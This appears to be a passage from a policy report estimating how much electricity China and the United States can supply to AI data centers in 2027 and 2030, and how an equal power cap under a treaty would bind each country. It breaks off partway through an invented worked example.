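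The "East Data, West Compute" program, which the government launched in 2021, avoids this problem by putting data centers near western power plants and sending the data over fiber-optic cables. It set off a construction boom in provinces such as Inner Mongolia and Guizhou. But connections to the coast proved too slow for AI services that must respond immediately, and some sites use as little as 20 percent of their capacity, according to Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*. That figure comes from unnamed sources and describes the worst cases. Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* reports that the government's target is at least 60 percent nationwide.

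Distance matters less for training, because no users are waiting for a reply. If chips were plentiful, companies could put training clusters in some of the empty western halls sooner than they could build new halls, provided the power and cooling systems were suitable. Most demand is still likely to stay near the coast. Wood Mackenzie's *Powering China's data centres* projects that data centers in Hebei, Shanghai and Zhejiang alone will use 148 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, an average of 17 gigawatts.

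Connecting a data center to the grid is "a non-issue in China", David Fishman of the consultancy Lantau Group told Bloomberg, in contrast to the long waits in the United States. Efficiency rules are a bigger hurdle. They limit power usage effectiveness, the facility's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. New large data centers must achieve 1.25 or lower, and those in the national computing hubs 1.2. These limits are harder to meet in hot coastal provinces, where cooling takes more energy. Under a power cap, however, the rules would help China. A 100-megawatt facility has 83 megawatts for computing at 1.2, compared with 67 at 1.5, the government's target for the 2025 average.

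### From nameplate capacity to reliable supply

China's wind and solar plants generated 2,300 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 263 gigawatts on average. Their nameplate capacity grew from about 1,400 to 1,840 gigawatts during the year, so they produced roughly 16 percent of what they would have produced at full capacity. At that rate, the 434 gigawatts added in 2025 will supply about 70 gigawatts on average.

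Some potential output also goes to waste because the grid has no room for it or nobody needs it at that hour. Solar plants lost 6.6 percent of their potential output this way in the first half of 2025, up from 3.9 percent a year earlier, and in Tibet the share was 34 percent. If every wind and solar plant in China lost 6.6 percent, the waste would average 19 gigawatts, more than twice what the country's AI chips needed at the end of 2025. Much of this power would be hard for data centers to use because it comes at midday or in remote places, and a data center that runs all night would need batteries or another source of power.

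Annual averages also don't show whether the grid can meet demand at its peak. For 2026, the China Electricity Council expected more than 400 gigawatts of new nameplate capacity but only about 100 gigawatts of new "effective" capacity, which planners can count on when demand is highest (廖, 2026, *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告*). It expected peak demand to grow by about as much as effective capacity, which would leave no extra room for AI.

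Peak demand grew more slowly than that. It reached 1,557 gigawatts in summer 2026, about 50 gigawatts above the 2025 record, according to Mysteel's *NDRC* (2026). Sxcoal's *China's power supply stable as summer peak enters critical phase, NEA* reports that the authorities had not needed to ask customers to cut back when demand hit 1,550 gigawatts in mid-July.

The table estimates how much reliable capacity China had for that summer. The thermal, wind and solar figures are year-end totals from Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026). The battery figure is for mid-2026 and comes from Kabakcı. Hydro and nuclear make up nearly all the rest. The shares available at peak are assumptions for a hot evening after sunset.

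| Source | Capacity, GW | Share available at peak | Reliable capacity, GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, gas and other thermal | 1,500 | 85% | 1,275 |
| Hydro and nuclear | 550 | 65% | 360 |
| Wind | 640 | 5% | 30 |
| Solar | 1,200 | 0% | 0 |
| Batteries | 145 | 50% | 70 |
| Total | | | 1,735 |

By this estimate, reliable capacity was 11 percent above peak demand. This reserve margin is below the 15 percent or more that grids typically aim for, according to Carrier Management (2026). *China's new energy storage capacity to reach 300 GW by 2030* (Tang, 2026) reports that China is aiming for a supply adequacy ratio above 1.1 by 2030. That ratio probably compares reliable supply with peak demand, which would mean a margin of just over 10 percent. The estimate of 1,735 gigawatts is consistent with that target, but it is imprecise. Changing the share of thermal capacity counted as reliable by five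 percentage points would move the estimate by 75 gigawatts.

Fishman gave a much higher figure in *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg 2025), saying that China's reserve margin had never fallen below 80 to 100 percent. He must have been counting wind and solar at or near their nameplate capacity. Counted that way, the margin in 2026 would be about 150 percent, but most of it would be solar and wind capacity that can't be relied on during a summer evening.

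Falling running hours can mislead in the same way. Solar panels run for few hours a year, so adding them lowers the national average even if coal plants are as busy as before. Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, cited the falling hours in Global Times' *China's electricity generation capacity hits 4.04 billion kilowatts by end-June* (2026) as a sign that generators have leeway.

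China's coal plants ran at about half their maximum output on average in 2025, when they made up 32 percent of the country's power capacity and produced 51 percent of its electricity. They could produce much more for most of the year, but they have little spare capacity on the hottest evenings.

### The forecast of 400 spare gigawatts

The best-known forecast of China's surplus comes from a Goldman Sachs research note of November 13, 2025, by Hongcen Wei, Daan Struyven and Samantha Dart. According to Murtaugh (2025), in *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US*, they expected China to have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030, three times the needs of all the world's data centers. Their figure is for effective capacity, which counts wind and solar at less than their full capacity. Wallstreetcn's *Electricity changes the AI competition landscape!* (2025) adds that the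 400 gigawatts equal 25 percent of peak demand, which implies that Goldman expected demand to peak at 1,600 gigawatts in 2030.

That peak looks too low. China's peak demand came within 43 gigawatts of it in 2026 and would pass 1,600 gigawatts in 2027 if it grew as much again. The government expects consumption to rise by about 600 terawatt-hours a year and reach 13,500 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average load of 1,540 gigawatts. Average load in 2025 was 79 percent of the peak. If that ratio holds, the 2030 peak will be about 1,950 gigawatts.

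Most of the new demand will not come from AI. Industry is switching from fossil fuels to electricity, and the government expects the number of electric and other new-energy vehicles to grow from 44 million to 110 million by 2030. BloombergNEF attributes only 6 percent of China's demand growth between 2024 and 2030 to data centers.

Goldman's 400 gigawatts also include the reserve that any grid has to keep. Goldman treats a 15 percent reserve margin as the critical level for American grids. Using its figure for Chinese peak demand, the same margin in China would take up 240 gigawatts and leave 160 for new users. China's own standard is lower, at 10 percent, which would leave 240 gigawatts for new users.

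China could have a surplus of about 400 gigawatts in 2030 if peak demand keeps growing slowly. If China adds 100 gigawatts of reliable capacity a year, as the China Electricity Council expected for 2026, and the peak grows by only 50 gigawatts a year, reliable capacity would exceed the 2030 peak by about 380 gigawatts, close to Goldman's forecast. About 200 gigawatts would remain after a 10 percent reserve. If the peak instead grew by 100 gigawatts a year, as the government's consumption forecast implies, China would need the whole surplus as reserve.

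### What cheap electricity is worth

Industrial electricity costs on average 30 percent less in China than in the United States, according to Bank of America analysts cited by Reuters. The gap may be wider for data centers. *Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race* (Zheng, 2026) reports a Washington Post calculation that Chinese data centers pay about 3 US cents per kilowatt-hour, a third of the American cost.

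Electricity on the coast probably usually costs more than three cents per kilowatt-hour. In Guangdong, a southern manufacturing province, users on the power market paid an average of 0.380 yuan (5.5 cents) per kilowatt-hour in 2025, according to 广东电力交易中心 (2026). Grid charges probably come on top of that.

The western provinces of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia subsidize electricity for data centers that use Chinese chips, cutting their bills by as much as half, according to Tom's Hardware's *China and America's AI war isn't just about compute, it's about energy*, which relies on another report. Data centers with foreign chips do not qualify. The subsidies followed complaints from technology companies about the cost of running domestic chips.

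The next table shows how much a subsidy of that size would cover. It uses the earlier estimates for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, with cooling included, and assumes that the chips run all year.

| System | Price per kWh | Power per H100-equivalent | Electricity cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 in the United States | 9 cents | 1.0 kW | $790 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix in China, unsubsidized | 6 cents | 2.5 kW | $1,310 |
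| Huawei CloudMatrix in China, half price | 3 cents | 2.5 kW | $660 |

Without a subsidy, cheaper Chinese power does not make up for the less efficient chips, but at half price it slightly more than makes up for them.

Electricity costs little compared with the hardware. An H100 chip that costs $40,000 and lasts four years costs $10,000 a year before electricity. With its supporting equipment, it draws nearly 1.8 kilowatts, or about 15,500 kilowatt-hours a year. At 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs $1,400, or 12 percent of the combined cost of chip and electricity. The share is about 9 percent at 6 cents and 4 percent at 3 cents. Moving from the American price of 9 cents to the subsidized Chinese price of 3 cents would therefore make computing only about 8 percent cheaper. The percentage saved would be even smaller if the cost of servers and buildings were included.

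Nationally, too, data centers' electricity bill is small compared with investment in AI data centers. Data centers used 1.2 percent of China's electricity in 2025, according to Rystad Energy, or about 125 terawatt-hours. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $7.5 billion. Goldman Sachs' *China’s AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025) forecasts investment more than nine times as large, even though the electricity bill covers all data centers, not just those for AI.

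For a treaty, the quantity of electricity available matters much more than its price. Cheap power might lead a Chinese company to run inefficient chips that an American one would scrap, but it cannot make up for a lack of chips, and it wouldn't let a country exceed a power cap.

### Estimates for 2027 and 2030

China could supply AI with the electricity already forecast for data-center growth, plus any reliable generating capacity left after meeting peak demand and keeping a 10 percent reserve.

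Rystad Energy expects China's data-center capacity to double to more than 60 gigawatts by 2030. The share used for AI and high-performance computing will rise from 39 percent in 2026 to 48 percent by 2030, according to Energy Connects' *Rystad: China's data centre capacity to double*. That share amounts to about 12 gigawatts in 2026, 15 in 2027 and 29 in 2030. Forecasts of electricity use are broadly consistent with these figures. BloombergNEF projects that data centers of all kinds will use 2 percent of national demand in 2030, which would average 31 gigawatts, while Wood Mackenzie forecasts 479 terawatt-hours, which would average 55 gigawatts.

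For the second source, all three estimates assume that China keeps adding 100 gigawatts of reliable capacity a year. Projects to supply this are planned. China has 291 gigawatts of coal plants in its pipeline, according to Carbon Brief's *Rush for new coal in China hits record high in 2025*, and plans to raise nuclear capacity from 66 to 110 gigawatts and battery capacity from 145 to 300. At similar rates of availability, these additions would provide about 365 gigawatts at peak, not counting new hydropower. However, the coal pipeline includes plants that developers have only proposed, and some old plants will close.

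The estimates differ in how fast peak demand grows and how much of the spare capacity AI can use. In the low case, the peak grows as fast as the government's consumption forecast implies, and AI gets only its planned share. In the central case, the peak grows more slowly and AI gets half of the capacity that is spare by 2030, because some of that capacity will be in the wrong province and other users will compete for the rest. In the high case, the peak keeps growing at its 2026 rate and AI gets all the spare capacity.

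For 2027, construction time is a tighter limit than electricity. The central case allows 10 gigawatts of AI data centers beyond those planned. The high case allows 30 gigawatts, which would roughly double China's data-center capacity in about a year.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in peak demand per year | 100 GW | 75 GW | 50 GW |
| Spare reliable capacity, 2027 | 10 GW | 40 GW | 65 GW |
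| Spare reliable capacity, 2030 | None | 90 GW | 200 GW |
| **AI power China could supply, 2027** | **15 GW** | **25 GW** | **45 GW** |
| **AI power China could supply, 2030** | **30 GW** | **75 GW** | **230 GW** |

The range for 2030 is wide because small differences in growth accumulate over four years. The high figure is what the grid could carry, and nobody is planning for AI to use that much. Doing so would take more than 200 gigawatts of AI data centers, over three times the capacity that Rystad Energy forecasts for all data centers in China. The low figure may be too pessimistic, since a government that prioritized AI could ration other users or build more plants.

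Coal would probably supply most of the extra electricity. In the central case, AI would draw about 45 gigawatts more than planned in 2030, or nearly 400 terawatt-hours over a year. If coal supplied all of it, that would equal about 7 percent of what Chinese coal plants generated in 2025. The government wants coal use to peak before 2030, and coal's share of generation fell below half in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Business Times' *China’s fossil fuel power tips towards annual drop on green boom* (2026). Coal supply could also be a problem, because safety inspections prompted by a mine accident in May cut production in Shanxi.

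China could supply more than these estimates if AI data centers agreed to shut down during the summer hours when the grid is most strained. A data center that closed for 50 hours a year would lose only 0.6 percent of its computing time. For the rest of the year it could use coal capacity that now sits idle. Raising coal plants' average output from 50 to 55 percent of capacity would provide about 60 gigawatts without any new plants.

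## How fast the United States can power new AI data centers

By the end of 2026, the AI chips in the United States could need 30 gigawatts of power or more. Companies can run them all only if they connect enough new data centers to the grid or build their own power plants. An American data center takes about two years to go from approval to first operation, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy estimate in *The Compute Coalition* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report built around a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI site. At that pace, most sites that will run in 2027 already have approval. The number running in 2030 depends on decisions that regulators and companies have yet to make.

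### Two queues

Power plants and large consumers wait in separate interconnection queues for permission to connect to the grid. A data center does not have to wait for any particular power plant, but a region that keeps adding data centers faster than it adds power plants eventually runs short of electricity.

The proposed power plants waiting to connect to the grid have more total capacity than the whole existing American power system. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted 2,061 gigawatts of proposed plants and batteries at the end of 2025 in its annual survey, "Queued Up", the American Public Power Association reported in July 2026. That was 10 percent less than a year earlier, after developers withdrew more than 750 gigawatts. The queue had fallen to 1,919 gigawatts by the end of June 2026, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026).

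Developers don't build most of the capacity they propose. Of the capacity they asked to connect to the grid between 2000 and 2020, 13 percent was running by the end of 2025 and 75 percent had been withdrawn. At the same rate, about 270 of the 2,061 gigawatts of proposed capacity would be built, much of it solar and wind. Developers drop more than 40 percent of projects even after signing a connection agreement.

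A shorter queue does not necessarily mean faster connections. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., had 31 gigawatts in its queue in June 2026, down from 424 in 2023, according to S&P Global (2026). Much of that drop occurred because PJM closed the queue to new requests in 2022 while it worked through the backlog. When PJM reopened it, more than 200 gigawatts qualified for the first round of studies.

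In 2025, the median power plant took well over three years from its first request to get a connection agreement, and more than five years to start operating. A plant that applied at the end of 2026 would therefore probably not run before 2032. Apart from a few fast-track programs, the grid's new supply for 2030 has to come from projects already in the queue. Natural gas plants, which can run whenever a data center needs them, made up 253 gigawatts of the queue at the end of 2025, 86 percent more than a year earlier. Interconnection.fyi later counted 414 gigawatts of gas, but most of the newer requests came too late to help by 2030.

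Large consumers' requests to connect to the grid are an even worse guide to what companies will build. In Texas alone, they total roughly 474 gigawatts, about 25 times what all the AI chips in the United States would have drawn at the end of 2025. A developer who wants one data center may apply to several utilities and build wherever the first offer arrives. Others apply before they have a tenant, because land with a grid connection sells for more. Industry insiders cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues say two-thirds of data center requests "vanish" when utilities ask developers to pay. Removing two-thirds of the Texas total would still leave about 160 gigawatts, far more than the state could connect by 2030.

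Grid operators' forecasts are a better guide because the operators discount some of these requests. PJM's 2025 forecast has peak demand growing by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centers, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. That is an average of 5 gigawatts of data centers a year in a region with about a fifth of the country's population.

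### What holds projects up

The first delay for a large project is the connection study. Engineers model the grid with the new load added, look for lines and equipment that would overload, and work out which upgrades the project needs. If another project drops out, they may have to redo the study. Data centers typically wait one to three years for a connection in the United States, three in California and up to seven in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers.

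Upgrades often include new transmission lines, which the United States has been slow to build. It added an average of 2,000 miles a year between 2012 and 2016, but only 700 a year between 2017 and 2021. Each line may need approval from several utilities, regulators, landowners and local governments.

Utilities also need transformers, which lower the high voltages used for transmission to levels customers can use. Large ones are built to order, and most are imported. Buyers in North America now wait more than two years on average, and sometimes five, up from about one year before the COVID-19 pandemic. Skilled workers are scarce, and tariffs on parts from China make it hard for manufacturers to plan.

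New gas plants face a similar wait for turbines. A large turbine, of roughly 50 megawatts or more, takes two to three years or longer to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. A company that ordered one at the end of 2026 would probably receive it in 2029 and would then have to install it. Smaller turbines arrive sooner, but they are also getting harder to find.

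Finally, the grid needs enough reliable capacity to meet peak demand. PJM uses auctions to pay power plants to be available in a future year. The July 2026 auction, for the year starting in June 2028, fell 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM needs to limit shortages to one in ten years, according to PJM (2026). The previous auction fell about 6,500 megawatts short and was the first in which the region as a whole missed the target. PJM still expects a reserve margin of 14.7 percent, so the shortfall raises the risk of blackouts on the worst days but doesn't mean the region will lack power in general.

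The price in PJM's capacity auction reached its cap of $325 per megawatt per day, bringing the total cost to $16.4 billion. Howland reports in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) that PJM's independent market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of that to data centers. Over the last four auctions, data centers accounted for nearly half of the cost.

Other regions are expected to face the same pressure. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards, projected in its 2025 long-term assessment that summer peak demand would grow by 224 gigawatts over ten years, mostly because of data centers.

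### Rules that are still changing

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates electricity transmission between states. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary directed it to consider a national rule for connecting loads above 20 megawatts. FERC then sought comment on ideas that included finishing connection studies within 60 days for data centers that agree to cut their consumption when the grid is strained.

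On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to show that their existing rules for large loads were adequate or to propose better ones. It has not issued a national rule. The regional approach lets each region suit its own market and reduces the risk of lawsuits, according to Willkie's *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026). Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC will dictate the solutions if the operators fall short, according to Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026).

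The economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive expect the approach to fail. They argue that the grid operators are neither independent nor disinterested on large loads, according to Mondaq's *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait*. The operators also developed when electricity demand was barely growing, and they let the queue of renewable plants outgrow the country's existing generating fleet.

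The six operators have filed their proposals, which Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares. Most would make large customers pay more of their connection costs and let them connect sooner if they accept interruptions. New England's operator would also require customers who want uninterrupted service to bring new power supply. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the Great Plains, would offer interruptible service for up to seven years.

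PJM's proposal is the most ambitious. PJM would study new power plants and large loads together in one 12-month process, which it says should be twice as fast as the current one. But it does not expect to accept the first applications until late November 2027. The first studies would therefore end in late 2028, and any project that then needed two years of construction would not be finished until late 2030.

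In October 2026, FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM proposal to cut power to large loads that lack matching new generation. It found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). FERC also suspended PJM's special auction for up to 6,831 megawatts of new capacity because of disputes over who should pay. The suspension lasts until February 28, 2027, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*. The winners would have until the year starting in June 2032 to begin operating, so some of that capacity might arrive too late for the estimates below.

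The main Texas grid, which FERC's orders do not cover, connects power plants in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the country. It is faster because it lets plants start before all the transmission upgrades are complete and reduces their output when lines would overload. But Texas paused approvals for large loads in August 2026. A pause of a few months would hardly affect the power available to data centers in 2030, but a long one would block new data centers in the market where many of the fastest projects have been built.

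Local opposition could also slow construction. Some counties and towns have imposed moratoria on new data centers, and legislators in several states have proposed statewide ones. A local moratorium often just delays a project somewhat and moves it to another county. A ban in a state with as many data centers as Virginia would slow construction much more. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider unlikely to take effect.

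The White House has tried to reduce this opposition. In March 2026 it obtained a pledge from large technology companies to pay for the power their data centers need, so that other customers' bills would not rise to cover it. The pledge may help companies win local approval, but it doesn't increase the supply of turbines or transformers.

### Ways around the wait

Developers who can't wait for the grid mostly turn to on-site generation, usually clusters of gas turbines or large gas engines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared 20 American projects from Epoch AI's database. Projects powered mainly on site took an average of 13 months from start to first operation, compared with 25 months for those relying on the grid. The researchers raised their own estimates to 18 and 30 months because the database probably overrepresents fast projects and because the queues have grown since. Both estimates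 exclude site selection and early permitting, and a site needs roughly another year after first operation to reach full power.

On-site power usually costs more per kilowatt-hour than grid power because developers need spare turbines, and often batteries, to match the grid's reliability. In the Carnegie model, doubling the price of turbines lowers the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt data center by $168 million, while a one-year delay costs $543 million. A developer would therefore pay much more for turbines to open a year earlier, if suppliers could deliver them.

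Most operators see on-site gas power as a temporary supply until they can connect to the grid. It works well for a few hundred megawatts but is harder at several gigawatts because few contractors have experience at that scale. Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, can be delivered in three to four months but cost much more. Developers of about 30 percent of planned American data centers expect to use on-site power, according to the research firm Cleanview.

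OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a good example of how fast a large AI data center can be built and powered. The developer received its first permit to install gas turbines within two weeks of applying. The first phase was running about 16 months after construction began, and by December 2025 the site had an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips drawing more than 200 megawatts. It has since grown to 590 megawatts of IT power, making it one of the largest AI sites in the world.

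xAI moved even faster at its first Colossus data center, in Tennessee, by starting to run mobile turbines before it had formal air permits. The site used roughly 460 megawatts of gas turbines and cut back when a 150-megawatt grid connection was ready. Few other developers could count on regulators to tolerate that. In Indiana, a site that Amazon built for Anthropic had nearly 500 megawatts running within 18 months, partly because construction and air-quality permitting went ahead at the same time.

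Solar panels with batteries avoid the turbine shortage and local air pollution. They need a lot of land, and one solar developer told the Carnegie researchers that getting permits for it is the main obstacle. Google is building a data center cluster in Minnesota with 1.9 gigawatts of wind, solar and batteries.

Companies can also restart closed power plants. Constellation Energy plans to reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center, and sell the electricity to Microsoft. When Constellation announced the plan in 2024, it expected to spend about $1.6 billion and take about four years to bring back 835 megawatts. That is around $1,900 per kilowatt, which is cheap for nuclear power. But the country has very few closed reactors in good enough condition to reopen, so restarts can add only a few gigawatts by 2030.

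### Cutting demand at peak hours

The largest source of quick supply may be capacity that the American grid already has but needs only at peak hours. As in China, data centers could use it if they drew less power during those hours.

In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new load the US grid could serve if that load could be cut when demand is high. They used several years of hourly demand data from 22 grid regions that make up about 95 percent of the country's peak demand. For each region, they added a constant new load and calculated how much of it would have to switch off to keep total demand below the region's past seasonal peaks.

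| Share of the new load's annual electricity that it gives up | New load the grid could take | Average length of each cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 2.5 hours |

Giving up 0.25 percent is equivalent to shutting down for 22 hours a year. In most of the affected hours, the new load would only have to use less power, so the cuts would be spread over more than 22 hours.

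These figures are upper limits. The study did not model whether transmission lines could carry the extra power to particular sites, and it assumed that existing plants would stay open and could run for more hours. Data centers would also compete with other electricity users for the spare capacity. The International Energy Agency's estimate is lower, at about 110 gigawatts of new data centers for the United States and the European Union together, if these data centers reduced their demand 1 percent of the time.

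Data centers can make these cuts by postponing training, moving work to another region or running on batteries. A battery that could power a 100-megawatt site for four hours would outlast the average cut in the Duke study. At an assumed $250 per kilowatt-hour of storage, it would cost $100 million, less than a fifth of the cost of a one-year delay. Batteries would be less useful in a heat wave, when cuts might be needed for many hours on several days in a row.

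The appeal of this option will depend on the new rules. PJM's proposed interruptible services would require customers to show that they could cut their power draw within five minutes. PJM would suspend a customer's service for 120 days after a first failure and end it after a second. An operator with batteries could probably meet that standard, but one that relied on moving a chatbot's users to another site would find it harder. One of the Southwest Power Pool's proposed services would cut off customers' power whenever the local price rose above 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, which could happen far too often for AI.

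### Whether power will limit American AI

Analysts disagree about how much limits on power supply will slow AI. In *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Maryam Cope argues that power supply now sets the upper limit on how quickly companies can deploy AI computing. She thinks progress depends on how much power a country can get and how efficiently it turns that power into AI output. She cites a warning from ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, that energy use could limit AI training unless the industry deals with its cost and power problems.

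Epoch AI takes the opposite view in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, arguing that companies can pay far more than the normal price for electricity because it costs so little compared with the hardware. That should let them get power from gas, solar panels with batteries, and flexible connections to the grid.

The Carnegie model supports Epoch AI's point about willingness to pay. A 100-megawatt site with Nvidia Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. Its electricity costs about $5.5 million a month at the model's assumed price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling that price for the site's whole life would cost $441 million, less than a one-year delay would. These results depend on an uncertain chip rental price of $10 an hour, and the model's authors consider its trends more reliable than any single figure. But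 revenue could fall a long way before electricity became a major cost.

PJM's auction prices are also small by comparison. At the cap of $325 per megawatt-day, capacity for a 100-megawatt site costs about $12 million a year. At the suspended special auction's average price cap of $555, it would cost about $20 million a year, or $300 million over a 15-year commitment. A developer would willingly pay that to avoid a year's delay.

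However, companies that can outbid each other for turbines still cannot collectively buy more than manufacturers make. Higher prices get the industry more power only if they lead to new factories, power lines and power plants, which take years to build. Epoch AI's argument is strong for any single project and for the period after about 2030, but weaker for 2028 and 2029, when manufacturers will still be working through orders placed before 2027.

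Cope gives no figures for how much power new data centers can get, and much of her evidence comes from company statements. Her claim that power, not chips, sets the limit also conflicts with the Center for a New American Security's finding that chip production had become a binding constraint. If both were equally scarce, companies would have little reason to pay for faster power, because they would lack the chips to use it.

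The time between a chip's sale and its first use would help settle the question. Epoch AI currently assumes three months. If the actual delay grew to six or nine months while data centers waited for grid connections, that would strongly support Cope's view. The share of chips not yet in operation is less useful because it also rises when sales grow quickly.

Both sides expect companies to pay more for power, so the useful evidence is how much new supply the higher prices bring. PJM's regular auctions can't show this because the price has been stuck at its cap. The special auction will be a better test. If developers offer much more than 6,831 megawatts at prices below the higher cap, money can buy new supply. If few developers bid, or most of the new plants can't start before 2032, the main obstacle is equipment and permits.

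Where companies choose to build would be a third kind of evidence. In the Carnegie model, the United States ranks second of ten countries as a place to build, but a further one-year delay would drop it to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, India and Canada. If American companies started building a much larger share of their new sites abroad, including in the Gulf, slow power connections at home would be a likely reason.

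For now, the evidence favors Epoch AI's view. American developers have opened very large sites in under two years, and there are few signs of chips sitting unused for long. The shortage of turbines and reliable capacity makes the years after 2027 much less certain.

### Estimates for 2027 and 2030

The estimates for 2030 start with the proposed power plants, totaling about 536 gigawatts, that had a draft or signed grid connection agreement at the end of 2025. Plants typically start operating about two years after signing, so most of those that aren't cancelled should be running by 2030. The table uses the assumption that developers build 60 percent of them, which is slightly optimistic given the record so far. It also uses the same availability at peak hours as the estimate for China.

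| Source | With an agreement | Built by 2030 | Share available at peak | Reliable capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 46 GW | 27 GW | 85% | 23 GW |
| Batteries | 165 GW | 100 GW | 50% | 50 GW |
| Wind | 73 GW | 45 GW | 5% | 2 GW |
| Solar | 247 GW | 150 GW | 0% | 0 GW |
| Total | 531 GW | 322 GW | | 75 GW |

With a reserve margin of 15 percent, 75 gigawatts of reliable capacity could serve about 65 gigawatts of new demand. AI will get only part of that, because electric cars, factories and ordinary data centers will need some and some old plants will close. Two-thirds of the new capacity is batteries, which can cover a peak of a few hours but need other plants to charge them. Gas plants that signed agreements in 2026 could add to the total if they have already secured turbines.

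AI gets 15 gigawatts of this new grid supply in the low case, 30 in the central case and 50 in the high case. These amounts are assumptions, as are the figures for on-site and flexible power. On-site generation provides about a third of the new AI power in each case, in line with Cleanview's count of planned projects. Flexible connections add nothing in the low case, where the new rules come too late or are too strict. They add 5 gigawatts in the central case and 20 in the high case. The high-case figure is about a quarter of the smallest figure in the Duke study.

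For 2026 and 2027, construction matters more than generating capacity. To start operating by the end of 2027, a grid-connected site needed approval by about mid-2025, and a site with on-site power needed it by mid-2026. The low, central and high cases all start from the 15 gigawatts in operation at the end of 2025 and assume that developers add as much in 2027 as in 2026. The central case adds 11 gigawatts a year, roughly what the Nvidia chips bound for the United States in 2026 would need. The low case adds 8 gigawatts a year because it assumes that about 30% of those chips have to wait for power. The high case adds 15 gigawatts a year, enough to power Google's and Amazon's own chips as well.

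| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI power running at the end of 2026 | 23 GW | 26 GW | 30 GW |
| Added in 2027 | 8 GW | 11 GW | 15 GW |
| New grid supply for AI, 2027–2030 | 15 GW | 30 GW | 50 GW |
| New on-site generation, 2027–2030 | 8 GW | 20 GW | 30 GW |
| New flexible connections, 2027–2030 | None | 5 GW | 20 GW |
| **AI power the United States could supply, 2027** | **30 GW** | **35 GW** | **45 GW** |
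| **AI power the United States could supply, 2030** | **45 GW** | **80 GW** | **130 GW** |

The figures in the last two rows are rounded to the nearest 5 gigawatts. The four-year totals include the 2027 additions, so the central case requires developers to add almost 15 gigawatts a year from 2028 to 2030. The high case requires about 28 gigawatts a year, nearly twice the pace it assumes for 2027. That would take quick approval of the new connection rules and a large increase in turbine deliveries.

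In the low case, additions fall to 5 gigawatts a year after 2027. That could happen if Texas kept its pause, PJM remained short of capacity and manufacturers delivered few turbines beyond existing orders. Companies would still have some time to avoid this. Assuming a site takes a year to reach full power, one that relies on the grid needs approval by mid-2027 to be fully running by the end of 2030, while one with its own power plant needs approval by mid-2028.

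## Calculating which side an equal cap binds harder

An equal cap takes more from whichever country would otherwise use more power for AI. On central estimates for 2027 and 2030, that is the United States, which would use two to three times as much as China even though China can add electricity far more easily. This could reverse by 2030, but only if China got many more chips than its own industry will probably make, or if American data centers got much less electricity than now seems likely.

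### The method

A country can run only as much AI power as its scarcest input allows. Its uncapped AI power, U, is therefore the smallest of three amounts:

U = min(power its chips would draw, electricity it can supply to them, power its firms will pay to install)

Money matters when a company could get both chips and electricity but doubts that another data center would earn back its cost.

A cap of C megawatts binds a country when C is below U. Under the cap the country runs the smaller of C and U, and multiplying that by its computing per megawatt, E, gives its computing:

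computing under the cap = E × min(C, U)

"Harder" can mean at least three things. A negotiator might count the megawatts given up, which is U − C for a country the cap binds and zero for one it doesn't. A company would care more about the share of its planned computing it gives up, 1 − C/U. That share doesn't depend on E, because the same kinds of chips run with or without the cap. A defense ministry would probably look at the change in the US lead, measured as American computing divided by Chinese computing.

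By all three measures, an equal cap binds harder on the country with more uncapped AI power. Because its U is larger, it loses more megawatts above C, and those megawatts are a larger share of its U. Its position relative to the other country also gets worse.

Under other kinds of limit, which side loses more can depend on the measure. Suppose a treaty took a large country from 100 gigawatts to 60 and a small one from 10 to 5. The large country would give up eight times as many gigawatts. But the small one would lose half its computing rather than 40 percent, and its AI power would fall from a tenth of its rival's to a twelfth.

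### An example with invented numbers

As an invented example, suppose that without a treaty the United States would run 30 gigawatts and China 6, and that American chips do 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt. Without a cap, the United States would then have 12.5 times as much computing as China (30 × 2.5 ÷ 6).

| Equal cap | US gives up | China gives up | US lead in computing |
|---|---|---|---|
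| 40 GW | Nothing | Nothing | 12.5 times |
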